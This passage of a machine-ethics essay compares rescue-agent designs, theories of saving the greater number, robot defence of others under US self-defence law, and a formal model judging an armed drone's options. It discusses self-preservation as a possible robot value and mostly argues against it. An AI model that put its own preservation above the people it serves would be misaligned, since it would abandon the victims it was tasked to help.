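Muñoz-Avila and Aha ran every agent on the same 1,000 random grids. Each grid was 20 by 20 cells, with five victims, each with a deadline of 45 time units, and five hazard zones of 4 by 4 cells. Agents considered extra victims only within five cells. In one condition, entering a hazard cell took six time units instead of the usual one. In the other, it took one but still counted as breaking the rule. The table shows the share of grids in which each agent rescued the assigned victim.

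| Agent | Hazards cost extra time | Hazards cost no extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Amoral | 0.726 | 1.000 |
| Utilitarian | lowest of the five | 0.633 |
| Deontic | 0.813 | 0.811 |
| Combined | relatively low | 0.507 |
| Dutiful | 0.812 | 0.811 |

With the time penalty, the deontic agent beat the amoral one, even though the amoral agent's only goal was to reach the assigned victim. The deontic agent went round hazard zones, which was usually faster than crossing them. If a victim is 28 steps away and the direct route crosses a zone four cells deep, the trip takes 28 + (4 × 5) = 48 units, which is too long. Going round usually adds no more than four steps, so the deontic agent arrives after about 32 units.

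Without the time penalty, the amoral agent's direct route always gets it to every victim before the deadline, since the longest possible trip, from one corner to the opposite one, is 19 + 19 = 38 steps. The deontic agent still fails in 19% of grids. Muñoz-Avila and Aha do not explain these failures, but most probably happen because the victim is in a hazard zone. Five zones cover at most 80 of the 400 cells, or 20%, and slightly less when they overlap.

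The amoral agent did badly in the first condition because its planner ignored the time lost to hazards, so the result does not show that moral rules make an agent better at its task. An agent whose only goal was to save John, and whose planner accounted for that time, would drive around most zones but enter one if John was inside. It should do at least as well as either of the other agents. In the second condition, the rule led the agent to lose nearly one in five of its assigned victims.

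Keeping to the order led to more rescues when there was no time penalty. The dutiful agent rescued an average of 1.540 people per grid, and the combined agent rescued 1.361. Over 1,000 grids, the combined agent rescued about 125 more unassigned people but 304 fewer assigned ones. A utilitarian choosing between these two designs would therefore choose the dutiful one.

### A rule with two possible purposes

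The agent's behaviour alone does not show whether it follows a deontic principle or aims at self-preservation. A designer could write the study's moral-sounding rule, "Do not enter hazards", to protect an expensive vehicle, and the agent would drive the same routes and break the rule just as rarely.

Other kinds of hazard could distinguish an agent protecting itself from one following a rule against endangering people. Suppose driving over a certain cell would release gas towards a shelter but leave the vehicle undamaged. The self-protecting agent would drive over it, and the rule-following agent would not. The simulation has no such cells, and its hazards only take time and add to the count of violations, without damaging the vehicle.

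The purpose of the rule matters most when John is inside a hazard zone. If the rule exists to protect the vehicle, an agent that leaves him there puts its own safety above his life, which reverses Asimov's ranking. If it is a moral rule, we should be able to say whom it protects. It might protect Sheila, if she is on board, or other victims who depend on the vehicle surviving. Neither justification applies when the vehicle is empty and only John is left to rescue.

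### Whether John has a stronger claim than Sheila

The dutiful agent treats the order as a commitment, but the study doesn't address whether John has a better claim to rescue than someone nearer. *Taurek's Three Arguments*, a set of teaching notes, distinguishes benevolent reasons to help, which depend on need, from reasons of justice, which depend on rights. Sheila's need is as great as John's, but a promise or a contract can give one person a right to help that other people lack.

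The user ordered the vehicle to fetch John, but John may not know this, so the order is not yet a promise to him. If the vehicle goes to Sheila instead, the user can complain that it disobeyed, but John has no more grounds for complaint than Sheila would have had if it had gone to him. John has a stronger complaint if a dispatcher has told him that help is coming and he has stopped trying to get out by himself. He also has a stronger complaint if a second vehicle is already on its way to Sheila, because he then has nobody else.

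Being nearer gives Sheila no right either. It only makes her rescue quicker, which may leave time for another.

First come, first served is a common way to settle such conflicts. *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (Reichert, Memon and colleagues, 2026) simulates a robot that is guiding one user when another asks for help. The robot judges each request by the other user's stated priorities. In one example, the robot is taking Alice and her small child to a bathroom when Bob, who is elderly, asks for the pharmacy. Bob himself ranks people with small children above elderly people, so the robot stays with Alice. If neither user's priorities favour the other, the robot falls back on a built-in rule such as first come, first served.

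John and Sheila would presumably give the same weight to a life in danger, so this method would apply the fallback rule and send the vehicle to John. But a victim may be first on a dispatcher's list only because they still had a working phone, and that luck doesn't give them a stronger claim to rescue.

Many people would also consider a victim's own conduct, such as whether Sheila had ignored an order to evacuate. Language models seem less likely to do so. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) gave 12 models a choice between two patients who needed the same kidney, one of whom had a habit, such as heavy drinking, that may have contributed to the illness. The models rated that patient about as responsible for the habit as people did (an average of 4.43 out of 5, against 4.42). But most people gave the kidney to the other patient, while the models mostly chose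 at random. A rescue agent built on such a model might choose between John and Sheila at random when its users expect it to consider what Sheila did.

If John and Sheila have equal claims, the order is a good enough reason to go to John. The vehicle has to pick one of them, and following the order is as good a way to choose as tossing a coin, and it also lets the dispatcher know where the vehicle is going. The order is harder to defend if following it leads to more deaths than it prevents.

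### One person against two

Suppose the vehicle starts at the bottom of column 10 on the same 20-by-20 grid, without hazards. John is at the top of column 1, Sheila is at the top of column 19, and Max is in the cell below her. The vehicle can drive up column 10 for 19 steps before it has to turn left for John or right for Sheila, each nine steps away. Whichever side it visits first, it needs at least 46 time units to reach the other, one more than the deadline allows, so it can save either John or both Sheila and Max.

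| Rule | John's chance | Sheila's and Max's chance | Average number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the order | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Save the greater number | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Toss a coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| Proportional lottery | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1.67 |

In *Should the Numbers Count?*, Taurek (1977) argues for tossing a coin. Of a choice between saving one person and saving five, he asks, "Why not give each person an equal chance to survive?" (quoted in *Save the Five*). He would also toss a coin between one and fifty. He thinks an outcome can only be worse for a particular person. Sheila's death would be worse for Sheila and Max's for Max, but nobody would suffer both deaths, so he sees no larger loss to set against John's.

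Taurek also argued from what people may do for themselves. Lawlor, in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, describes Taurek's case, in which David needs a whole dose of a drug to survive and five other people need only a fifth of it each. Taurek thought that David could take the drug if it were his, and that anyone else may therefore give it to him. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, replied that David has this permission because the life at stake is his own. If Parfit is right, the argument does not apply to a rescue vehicle, because the vehicle's own survival is not at stake.

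Parfit also rejected the claim that losses to different people don't add up. Fifty headaches involve about as much suffering whether one person has them all or fifty people have one each. He thought saving the larger group does treat people equally: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." He granted that there is some reason to give the person on the smaller side a chance, but thought the extra lives outweigh it.

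This reply will not persuade Taurek if he simply denies that more deaths are worse. *Save the Five* tries to reach the same conclusion from a premise he could accept, that we should improve one person's chance of survival if we can do so without affecting anyone else. Its example has six people, but the argument also works with three. Suppose the vehicle knows that two victims are together and one is alone, and that each is equally likely to be the one alone. For each person, it makes a separate decision whether to save them only if they are alone or only if they are not. The second option raises that person's chance of survival from 1/3 to 2/3 and changes nothing for the others. Choosing it for all three means sending the vehicle to the pair.

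A defender of the coin flip can answer that the vehicle knows John is the one who is alone. *Save the Five* replies that learning a name or seeing a face is too trivial to cancel a duty to save the pair, though detailed knowledge of the people's lives might. This reply suits a rescue vehicle well, because it may know only its victims' positions on a map.

Taurek himself allowed an exception for a jointly owned rescue ship. Its owners might all agree in advance to save the greater number, since nobody knows which group they will be in and the policy gives each the best chance of rescue. The same reasoning seems to apply to a publicly funded vehicle, except for someone on a remote farm, who would almost always be in the smaller group. Parfit considered a similar complaint, that it is unfair to charge David for a service that will always save the other five, and suggested that the five should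 pay his share.

The proportional lottery is a compromise that gives each side a chance in proportion to its size. *The Disrespectfulness of Weighted Survival Lotteries* (Adams, 2020) explains its appeal, which is that each extra person changes the odds. If a rescuer must choose between John and the pair of Sheila and Max, a coin toss gives John the same chance he would have against Sheila alone, so Max's presence makes no difference. Saving the greater number has a similar fault, because a second person on John's side would make no difference if there were three people on the other.

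In another version, the agent draws one person's name and saves that person and everyone else it can. Tank, Wendler and Carstensen-Mainka (2024) point out in *Absolute Fairness and Weighted Lotteries* that the leading versions give the same chances when nobody belongs to more than one group. A two-seat vehicle can easily break that condition. If a fourth victim is waiting beside Sheila and Max, the vehicle can take any two of those three. Drawing one of the four names gives John a 1/4 chance. If his name isn't drawn, a second draw fills the other seat, so each of the other three has a chance of 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2.

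In the original case of one against two, the lottery also saves a third of a life less per mission, on average, than going straight to the pair. *Weighted lotteries in life and death cases* (2007) objects that we should share out the good of being saved, not the chance of it, since John gains nothing from a lottery he loses.

Adams raises a problem that is worse for a moving vehicle. A rescuer sees one person on one rock and two on another. The lone person wins the lottery, so he heads there. On the way he notices a third person on the other rock and holds a new lottery at 1/4 to 3/4. The group of three wins, so he turns round. Then he notices one more person on each rock. The groups are now two and four, which is the original proportion, so on the reading Adams thinks most plausible the first result stands and he must turn back. Adding one person to each side has reversed his duty, although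 the two newcomers have equal claims.

In the grid above, suppose the vehicle goes five steps left towards John, turns and goes ten steps right, then turns again. It reaches John after 19 + 5 + 10 + 14 = 48 time units, when all three deadlines have passed, so it saves nobody, like the robot that dithered. An agent that uses a lottery should therefore hold it once, as late as it safely can, and keep to the result unless it learns that much more is at stake than it thought.

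For strangers with equal claims, the argument from each person's chances favours going to Sheila and Max, even though the order names John, and it does not depend on adding up losses. A promise to John would make the choice much harder, because leaving him would then wrong him in particular. The vehicle has 19 steps before the routes divide, so it can ask the dispatcher whether anyone has made such a promise.

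## A robot that sees a person being attacked

In the rescue cases, the danger came from a hole, a fire or a flood, and nobody present had done anything wrong. When one person attacks another, the robot may be able to end the danger by hurting the attacker.

Suppose a robot is walking Helen home when a man with a knife pins her against a wall so that she cannot get away. The robot can drag him off her, wedge itself between them, sound an alarm and call the police, or drive away undamaged. *A Broad View on Robot Self-Defense* (Cooney, Shiomi and colleagues, 2023) takes this kind of scene as its main case. It defines robot self-defence as a robot's use of force to protect a person in its care from an immediate physical threat when safe retreat is impossible. Despite the name, the robot is defending Helen, not itself.

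Self-preservation favours driving away, though the robot could call the police as it goes. The utilitarian principle favours the option likely to cause the least harm, including harm to the attacker. A strict deontic principle might rule out force altogether. A proposal published by Common Dreams (2022) would bar police robots from any force against people, "including pushing, nudging, or pressing them". Under the same rule, Helen's robot could only raise the alarm or stand in the way. Self-defence doctrine permits more, but only under certain conditions.

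### The conditions for using force

The Model Penal Code, a template for state criminal law in the United States, permits force that the defender believes is "immediately necessary" against another person's unlawful force. Hawaii Revised Statutes' *General Principles of Justification* follows the Code closely but adds that the belief must be reasonable. It also lets someone defending another person use the force that the victim could have used, if the victim needs the help.

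| Condition | What it means | In the underpass |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful attack | The attacker has no right to use force | Met, unless he is, say, a plain-clothes officer arresting Helen |
| Immediacy | The victim needs protection now | Met until he gives up and leaves |
| Necessity | Nothing milder would protect her | Depends on whether an alarm or a shield would stop him |
| Proportionality | Deadly force only against threats such as death, serious injury, kidnapping or rape | A knife attack qualifies, a slap does not |
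| Reasonable belief | A reasonable person would see the situation the same way | Depends on what the robot can detect |

These rules are defences for people charged with crimes, and nobody can prosecute a robot. They still describe what a person in the robot's place could rightly do, and its owner or operator might have to rely on them.

The robot can't assume that the person it accompanies is the victim. In one case noted in the Hawaii Revised Statutes, a man dragged a woman by the hair and claimed to be protecting his girlfriend. His defense failed because his girlfriend was the aggressor. A robot assigned to Helen could easily make the same mistake.

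Legal rules also differ about how early a defender may act. *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson, 2023) describes the usual American test as imminence, meaning that the harm is happening or about to happen. Hawaii's slightly wider rule requires only that the attacker threaten unlawful force on the present occasion, so the defender needn't wait for him to load his gun.

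Necessity is probably a stricter requirement for a robot than for a person. If a human passer-by can stop the man only by hitting him with a bottle or by blocking the knife with her own arm, she may use the bottle. A robot can block the knife, because its owner can repair it, so it may not need to hit him. But if the man is pressed so close to Helen that nothing fits between them, the robot has to grab him, and restraint counts as force under Hawaii law. If it then confines him, it must release him as soon as it safely can, unless somebody has arrested him.

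A heavy robot could easily use disproportionate force. A Hawaii court classed a blow with a baseball bat that broke a person's arm as deadly force, and a steel arm could do the same damage. According to the commentary on Hawaii's code, an aggressor who intends only moderate harm and meets a deadly response may defend himself with deadly force. If the man had merely shoved Helen and the robot had tried to crush him, the right to self-defence would have shifted to him.

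Cooney and colleagues suggest several conditions for a robot's use of force, one of which is that force will probably cause less harm than doing nothing. This is a utilitarian test, and self-defence doctrine has no such condition. Suppose five men are about to break Helen's arm, and the robot can stop them only by breaking one arm each. If every injury counts equally, the robot should not intervene under the utilitarian test. Under the doctrine, it may protect her from all five, because each is taking part in an attack that she has done nothing to deserve. Cooney and colleagues also think that a larger gang makes helping the victim more desirable, which fits the doctrine better than their test.

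Hawaii has a defence called choice of evils, which weighs total harm, and its commentary justifies killing a few people to save many. But the state's courts have refused to apply choice of evils where self-defence or defence of others already covers the case.

The doctrine permits the robot to help Helen but does not require it to. Any requirement would come from its job of seeing her home safely, or perhaps from a law that imposes a duty to rescue.

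### When there is a way out

Suppose the man loses his grip on Helen, who is now standing beside an open door that locks from the inside. He raises the knife again. The robot could stop him by ramming him at full speed, but that might kill him.

Under the Model Penal Code, people may not use deadly force if they know they can avoid the need for it by retreating in complete safety. Helen can retreat safely through the door, so Hawaii's version of the rule requires a defender who knows this to try to get her out before using force. New Jersey courts give jurors a similar instruction. Under a stand-your-ground rule, Helen may stay and fight wherever she has a right to be, and the robot may ram her attacker. Cooney and colleagues counted 28 US states in 2023 that imposed no duty to retreat in such places, ten of them with explicit stand-your-ground wording. The same act can therefore be lawful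 in one state and a crime in another.

The two rules conflict in fewer cases than this suggests, because the Code's duty to retreat applies only to deadly force and doesn't normally apply in the defender's own home. Helen could push the man away without looking for an exit. If the attack took place in Helen's hallway, both rules would let her stand her ground.

The duty to retreat also doesn't give the robot a reason to leave without Helen. In Hawaii, a person defending someone else has to retreat only if they know that retreating will make the other person completely safe. Driving away would keep the robot safe but leave Helen with the man.

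A robot might have to retreat more often than a person would, because the duty to retreat depends on what the defender knows. A person in a panic may not notice a fire door, but a robot with a plan of the building would know it was there. The robot would still have to know that Helen could reach the door safely.

These doctrines conflict over whether the robot may ram the attacker before trying to get Helen out the door. The stand-your-ground rule permits ramming first but doesn't require it, so a robot that always tries the door first complies in every state. Helen may refuse to leave, but Hawaii's statute requires a defender only to try to persuade her.

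There is also a practical reason to prefer escape. Cooney and colleagues cite evidence that violent crime rose after US states expanded the right to stand one's ground, and they worry that people with robot protectors might be slower to flee.

### When the man attacks the robot

Now suppose the man lets go of Helen and starts hitting the robot. Zhu and colleagues point out that a robot is property and, unlike a person, has no right to preserve itself. Courts also read the relevant words narrowly. In 1980 a Hawaii appeals court held that a dolphin is not "another" under the choice-of-evils rule, so a robot probably wouldn't count either. The later case of a model told that it will be shut down covers whether an AI could ever have such a right.

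The rules on defence of property apply instead. In Hawaii, whoever possesses the robot may use force to stop the damage, but must first ask the man to stop, unless asking would be useless, dangerous or too slow. Deadly force is lawful only in narrow circumstances, for example if the man is committing a serious property crime and has already threatened somebody with deadly force. It might be lawful against a man with a knife, but mainly because he is a danger to people.

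Those rules cover what Helen or the owner may do in person. A robot that hits back by itself is more like a device for protecting property. Hawaii allows such devices only if they create no substantial risk of death or serious injury, are reasonable in the circumstances, and are either customary or clearly announced. These conditions would allow a siren but not an arm that breaks wrists.

The leading cases on such devices concern spring guns, which fire when an intruder moves a wire. In *Katko v. Briney*, decided by the Supreme Court of Iowa in 1971, a couple had wired a shotgun to a bedroom door in an empty farmhouse after ten years of break-ins. The gun destroyed much of a man's lower leg when he came to steal old bottles and fruit jars. A jury awarded him $20,000 in compensation and $10,000 in punitive damages, and the court upheld the award. The law values life and limb above property,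 and owners may not use a device to do what they could not lawfully do in person.

In *People v. Ceballos* (1974), the Supreme Court of California was stricter. A pistol wired to a garage door had shot a 16-year-old in the face, and the owner argued that he could lawfully have fired it himself had he been there. The court held that this would not excuse him in a criminal case, even if true. It reasoned that a person who is present might realise there is no need to shoot, while deadly devices are "without mercy or discretion" and also endanger children, firefighters and police officers.

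*The Spring Shotgun Case, and What it Tells Us About Security Robots* (Meyerowitz, 2019) connects the Iowa case with machines that guard buildings. According to Cooney and colleagues, Elizabeth Joh rejects the comparison because robots will have some ability to tell a deadly threat from an innocent mistake or a petty theft. That would answer California's objection only if the robot is good at telling them apart. Both buildings were empty, so neither court had to decide about a machine protecting somebody like Helen. The trial judge in the Iowa case told jurors that a spring gun could be justified against an intruder who was endangering human life. That leaves some room for a robot bodyguard, more than the California ruling does.

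A human operator would remove much of the difficulty. Iowa Code's *Defense of property* does not authorize a spring gun or trap left "unattended and unsupervised", and Iowa Code's *Spring guns and traps* (2017) makes it a crime to set one that can cause serious injury. In 2016, Dallas police killed a gunman with explosives carried by a bomb-disposal robot that they controlled remotely. Joh's *Policing Police Robots* describes this as the first time American police deliberately used a robot armed with deadly force. The robot could not make decisions, so the officers had to judge whether the conditions for force were met.

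Helen is better off if the man attacks the robot, because she can run while he is busy. Under every value system except self-preservation, the robot should stay and take the damage, unless she needs it for something else, such as carrying her oxygen. Many people seem to agree that a robot should not hit back. Cooney and colleagues cite a study by Bartneck and Keijsers in which people found it more acceptable for a bullied human to fight back than for a bullied robot.

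### When somebody is afraid of the robot

People have much more freedom to destroy a robot that frightens them than its owner has to hurt them to protect it. Zhu and colleagues explain that a defender must reasonably believe that physical harm is imminent and must respond in proportion. The belief can be mistaken as long as it is reasonable. Since breaking a robot damages only property, it can be a proportionate response to a threat too small to justify seriously injuring a human attacker.

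In Zhu and colleagues' main example, a robot that is working correctly comes up behind a tired person walking home alone at night. It follows quietly, keeping a distance that its program defines as polite, and then speeds up to pass. They think the person could be justified in attacking it. In another example, a legged robot bumps into somebody at a blind corner and enters its "safe mode" by sitting down. The unexpected movement makes the person feel less safe.

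People have clearer ways than robots to show that they mean no harm. In *Rowe v. United States*, which Zhu and colleagues discuss, a man kicked another man and then stepped back, and the other man came at him with a knife. Stepping back restored the kicker's right to defend himself, because people widely understand it as withdrawing from a fight. Robots have no equivalent signal that strangers would recognise.

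Suppose a passer-by comes round the corner into the underpass and sees a machine gripping a struggling man, whose knife has slid out of sight. Defence of others is judged on the circumstances as she reasonably believes them to be, so she may be justified in smashing the robot even though it was right to hold him. The robot shouldn't fight her off, since she has done nothing wrong and it has only itself to protect from her. But if it lets go of the man, Helen is in danger again. Its best chance is to explain itself before anybody arrives, for example by announcing loudly that the man has a knife and that the police are on the line.

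In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Self-defense against overflying drones*, the legal scholars Michael Froomkin and Zak Colangelo propose warning lights, markings and registration numbers for mobile robots, to show people what a robot can do. They would also ban weaponised robots, which would give people less reason to assume that an approaching robot is armed.

Froomkin and Colangelo also see limits to self-help. Where only property is at stake, people generally may not do more damage than they prevent, so they may not shoot a drone merely for crossing their land in a city. Ryan Calo, quoted in Stanford CIS's *Can you shoot down a drone on your land?*, likewise thinks shooting one down would probably require a physical threat to a person, or perhaps to property. Froomkin and Colangelo add that if the force allowed depends on how valuable a robot appears to be, manufacturers have a reason to make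 their robots look expensive.

### What people in Japan and the United States accepted

Cooney and colleagues reviewed the research on robots and violence, then asked the public for its views. They took the first 50 search results from each of three databases, added 60 papers by hand and removed 12 duplicates. They judged 107 of the remaining 198 papers relevant. None directly addressed their subject, defence as a secondary function of a robot built for other work.

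The survey had 304 participants in Japan and 307 in the United States. Removing invalid answers left 299 and 249. Each participant watched eight animated videos in random order, each eight seconds long. In each video, an attacker strikes a victim and a defender steps in. Participants rated how far they accepted the defender's actions, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| Defender | Attacker | Attack | Defence | Country with higher acceptance |
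|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | Non-lethal | Pushing | United States |
| Humanoid robot | Human | Non-lethal | Pushing | United States |
| Driverless car | Human | Non-lethal | Pushing | United States |
| Human | Humanoid robot | Non-lethal | Pushing | No significant difference |
| Humanoid robot | Humanoid robot | Non-lethal | Pushing | No significant difference |
| Humanoid robot | Human | Lethal | Firearm | United States |
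| Humanoid robot | Human | Lethal | Pushing | Japan |
| Humanoid robot | Human | Lethal | Disarming | Japan |

Average acceptance fell below the neutral point only once, for the driverless car in Japan. Across all eight videos, the difference between the countries was small and not statistically significant (p = 0.056). Japanese participants preferred a human defender to a robot, while Americans showed no significant preference. In both countries, people preferred a robot that pushed or disarmed a lethal attacker to one that shot him.

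That preference matches the necessity condition. A lethal attack makes a lethal defence proportionate, but participants still favoured less force when less was enough. Japanese participants also accepted the same force more readily against a robot attacker than against a human one, which is roughly in line with the law.

The comparison between countries is weaker. The researchers discarded 19% of the American responses and under 2% of the Japanese ones. Men made up 69% of the American sample and 48% of the Japanese, and Cooney and colleagues note that men tend to be more in favour of firearms and force. The larger share of men may therefore explain some of the American tolerance for an armed robot. Public approval in a survey also may not last. In 2022 San Francisco's supervisors reversed their decision to let police use robots for lethal force.

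The videos also left out the hardest part of the job, which is judging whether an attack is happening and who the attacker is. Each showed a real attack with an obvious attacker, and the defender always picked the right person and succeeded. People who accept that robot might feel differently about one that sometimes mistakes a hug for an attack and tackles an innocent person.

### Fault, punishment and mistakes

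Justice supports protecting Helen because the man created the danger and could end it by stopping, while she has done nothing. If one of them has to get hurt, it is fairer that he does, and that judgment doesn't depend on adding up injuries.

This reasoning is weaker when the attacker is not to blame. A man in a psychotic episode can be just as dangerous as a robber. Helen may still defend herself against him under Hawaii law, because its definition of unlawful force includes acts for which the attacker has an excuse but no justification. Justice does not require her to let him stab her either, but because he is not at fault, justice gives the robot a stronger reason to accept damage to itself to avoid hurting him. The same is true when the attacker is a child.

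It is also unjust to punish somebody and call it defence. Once the man drops the knife and runs, Helen is no longer in danger, and any further blow is revenge, or at best part of an arrest, which has its own rules. The Iowa farmhouse case shows how defence and punishment can be confused. The husband said that he set the gun because he was "mad and tired of being tormented". A court fined the intruder $50 for the theft and suspended a 60-day jail sentence, but the gun had already put him in hospital for 40 days and left him with a permanent deformity. A robot's designer can make the same mistake without being angry, for instance by programming it to hit repeat offenders harder.

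The most serious question of fairness arises when a robot misjudges who is a threat. Zhu and colleagues warn that new technologies have often done the most harm to groups that were already badly treated, and they mention police robots patrolling low-income Black neighbourhoods. They don't measure how often a robot would misjudge people from different groups.

Suppose robots observe 100,000 close encounters a year, half involving people from group A and half from group B. Ten are attacks, and the robots detect nine. They also raise a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 harmless encounters with group A and 3 of every 1,000 with group B, which makes about 50 false alarms for A and 150 for B. Only 9 of the 209 alarms are real, or about 4%, even though the robots judge well over 99% of encounters correctly. An owner could hardly claim that such an alarm alone gave reasonable grounds to believe somebody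 was an attacker.

A utilitarian robot would weigh the harm it expects to prevent against the harm it expects to cause. Let p be the probability that the attack is real. If pushing a real attacker prevents 9 units of harm and pushing an innocent person causes 1, the robot should push when 9p > 1 − p, so when p is above 10%. At 4% it should only sound a siren, which does little harm if there is no attack. At 20% it should push, although four out of five people it pushes will be innocent. Self-defence doctrine would probably not allow that, because a belief that is usually false is hard to call reasonable.

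Each of those innocent people has a complaint, and in this example three-quarters of them belong to group B. The designers could make the error rates equal by raising group A's to 3 in 1,000, but that would wrong 100 more people, so equal rates are not enough. A better rule is to require much stronger evidence before the robot touches anyone than before it sounds an alarm, and to check that the robot meets that standard for each group separately. This will sometimes make the robot slower to help a real victim, and if the robot is less accurate for one group, the designers must also check that victims from that group do not wait longer for help.

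## An armed drone judged by three ethical frameworks

Helen's robot could take a blow for her and only the robot would be damaged, but a drone in a war may sacrifice more than itself when it shields somebody. In *Embedded ethics*, Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018) invented such a case and built a formal model for judging the drone's options under three value systems, which they call ethical frameworks.

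The drone's mission is to destroy an automated enemy missile launcher that, according to intelligence reports, will target an ammunition factory of great strategic value to the drone's side. Before the drone can do so, a missile takes off towards a supply shed near civilians.

The drone can fly into the missile's path. This saves the civilians but destroys the drone, and the launcher will then probably fire at the factory. Or it can carry on and destroy the launcher, which protects the factory but lets the missile hit the shed and harm the civilians.

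### From a decision to a verdict

The model represents a state of the world as a list of facts, each with two possible values. A decision leads to an event, such as the missile hitting the drone. The event's effect is a new state, in which the same facts may have different values.

| Fact | At the start | Drone blocks the missile | Drone destroys the launcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians | Safe | Safe | Harmed |
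| Drone | Undamaged | Destroyed | Undamaged |
| Goal of destroying the launcher | Not reached | Not reached | Reached |
| Factory | Undamaged | Threatened | Undamaged |

The model separates decisions from events so that it can cover an agent that lets something happen by doing nothing, which also counts as a decision. Bonnemains and colleagues leave doing nothing out of the drone's options. Hovering would be plainly worse than destroying the launcher, because it would leave the civilians harmed and the factory threatened.

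The designers classify each fact in an effect as positive or negative. If the drone blocks the missile, the civilians' safety is the only positive fact and the other three are negative. If the drone destroys the launcher, the harm to the civilians is the only negative fact.

A decision is acceptable under a framework if it breaks none of that framework's principles, unacceptable if it breaks at least one, and undetermined if neither can be established. The model assumes that the drone has complete and certain information about its options and their effects, and that every human life counts equally.

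### The three tests

Under the utilitarian test, a decision is acceptable if it leads to better positive facts than the alternative and to less bad negative facts. The alternative is then unacceptable. If neither decision meets both conditions, both are undetermined.

Bonnemains and colleagues put the civilians in one field, "human", and the drone, its goal and the factory in another, "goods". If neither field ranks above the other, the two effects cannot be compared, so both decisions are undetermined. If people rank above goods, the civilians' safety is better than all three goods together, and harming the civilians is worse than losing all three, so blocking the missile is acceptable and destroying the launcher is not.

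The deontic test classifies a decision as good, neutral or bad in itself, regardless of its results. Good and neutral decisions are acceptable. Bonnemains and colleagues assume both of the drone's decisions are good, so both pass.

The doctrine of double effect sometimes permits an agent to cause harm as a side effect when it could not use the same harm as a means. In the model, a decision has to meet three conditions:

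1. The decision is good or neutral in itself.
2. No negative fact is an end, or a means to a positive fact.
3. The negative facts are proportional to the positive ones.

The model cannot represent intentions, so Bonnemains and colleagues assume that a negative fact is never the drone's goal. They still require that it not be the means to a good result. They treat the drone's destruction as the means of saving the civilians, so blocking the missile is unacceptable. Destroying the launcher meets this requirement because harming the civilians does nothing to protect the factory.

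A harm is proportional to a benefit if it is less important or about equally important. Bonnemains and colleagues assume that harm to the civilians is proportional to keeping the factory safe, but not to keeping the drone undamaged. They offer two ways to compare a set of harms with a set of benefits. The first, which can be called the each-harm version, requires every harm to be proportional to at least one benefit. The second, the each-benefit version, requires every benefit to have at least one harm that is proportional to it. Blocking the missile is proportional under both versions. Destroying the launcher is proportional under the each-harm version because the harm to the civilians is proportional to keeping the factory safe, but not under the each-benefit version because no harm is proportional to keeping the drone undamaged.

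| Value system | Block the missile | Destroy the launcher |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian, fields not ranked | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Utilitarian, people above goods | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| Deontic | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Double effect, each-harm version | Unacceptable | Acceptable |
| Double effect, each-benefit version | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Self-preservation (not in the model) | Unacceptable | Acceptable |

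With the each-benefit version, double effect forbids both of the drone's options, which puts it in a prohibition dilemma. Double effect also forbids both options in another case that Bonnemains and colleagues tested, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody pushes a heavy man off a bridge into its path. Pushing him is forbidden because they class the act as bad in itself and because his death would be the means of saving the five. Doing nothing is also forbidden, because five deaths are not proportional to saving one man.

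### Which verdicts depend on a contestable input

Most of these verdicts change if the designers change a single assumption.

| Changed assumption | Result |
|---|---|
| The factory's safety also counts as a "human" fact | Utilitarian: both undetermined |
| Letting the missile hit the shed counts as a bad act | Deontic: destroying the launcher is unacceptable. Double effect: both unacceptable |
| Blocking the missile, not losing the drone, is what saves the civilians | Double effect: blocking the missile is acceptable |
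| Harm to the civilians is not proportional to saving the factory | Double effect: both unacceptable |

Because the framework always ranks people above goods, a sprained ankle would count for more than the whole factory. Bonnemains and colleagues admit that this ranking ignores the size of each loss. The ranking also treats the factory as only a building. If people work there, neither option is better in both utilitarian comparisons unless the designers also rank the civilians against the workers.

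A utilitarian would normally count people and estimate probabilities instead. Suppose the missile will injure three civilians unless the drone blocks it, and the launcher, unless destroyed, has an 80% chance of hitting the factory and injuring ten workers. Blocking the missile leads to eight expected injuries and destroying the launcher leads to three, so the drone should destroy the launcher. The model gives the opposite answer when it ranks people above goods.

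The deontic verdicts depend on how the designers describe each act. "Destroying the launcher" and "letting a missile hit civilians" describe the same decision, but the second sounds much worse. Bonnemains and colleagues have no general method for classifying acts, and they raise a similar problem by asking whether it is bad for an agent to do nothing when it hears someone lie.

Their claim that the drone's destruction is a means looks wrong even by their own definition, under which one fact is a means to another if it brings the other about in every possible future. An enemy gun could shoot the drone down on its way to the missile, and the civilians would be no safer. The drone protects them by blocking the missile's path, and a tougher drone that survived the hit would protect them just as well. On this reading, the drone's destruction is a side effect, and the doctrine of double effect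 permits the sacrifice.

The condition that harm must not be a means to the good outcome is also far too strict when the only harm is to equipment. A firefighter may have to break down a door to reach someone, and the model would reject the rescue because it depends on that damage. Bonnemains and colleagues note that their version of double effect forbids self-sacrifice, and ask whether we shouldn't expect a machine to sacrifice itself when a human life is at stake.

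The paper's assumption about proportionality fits badly with its utilitarian ranking. In the utilitarian ranking, harm to people outweighs any loss of goods, but in the proportionality test, harm to the civilians is no more important than the loss of the factory, or only slightly more. If the drone used the utilitarian ranking in both tests, double effect would reject destroying the launcher under either version.

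More strangely, the each-benefit version can reject a decision because of an extra benefit, which shouldn't make the decision less acceptable. Destroying the launcher would pass if the factory's safety were the only benefit, but it fails because the drone also survives. The each-harm version is better, but it never adds harms together, so a decision that causes a hundred harms could pass if each one is proportional to the same benefit.

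Bonnemains and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that a formal model is useful partly because it shows exactly where the designers' own judgments enter. Somebody also has to decide which framework the drone should follow when the verdicts differ, and that decision requires a separate method.

### Adding self-preservation

In the model, the drone's survival is only one of the goods. Self-preservation as a separate value system would accept any decision that leaves the drone in working order, so it favors destroying the launcher. The each-harm version of double effect gives the same verdicts for different reasons. If the drone could send a cheap decoy into the missile's path, self-preservation would allow this, but the model's version of double effect would still forbid it, because losing the decoy would be the means of saving the civilians.

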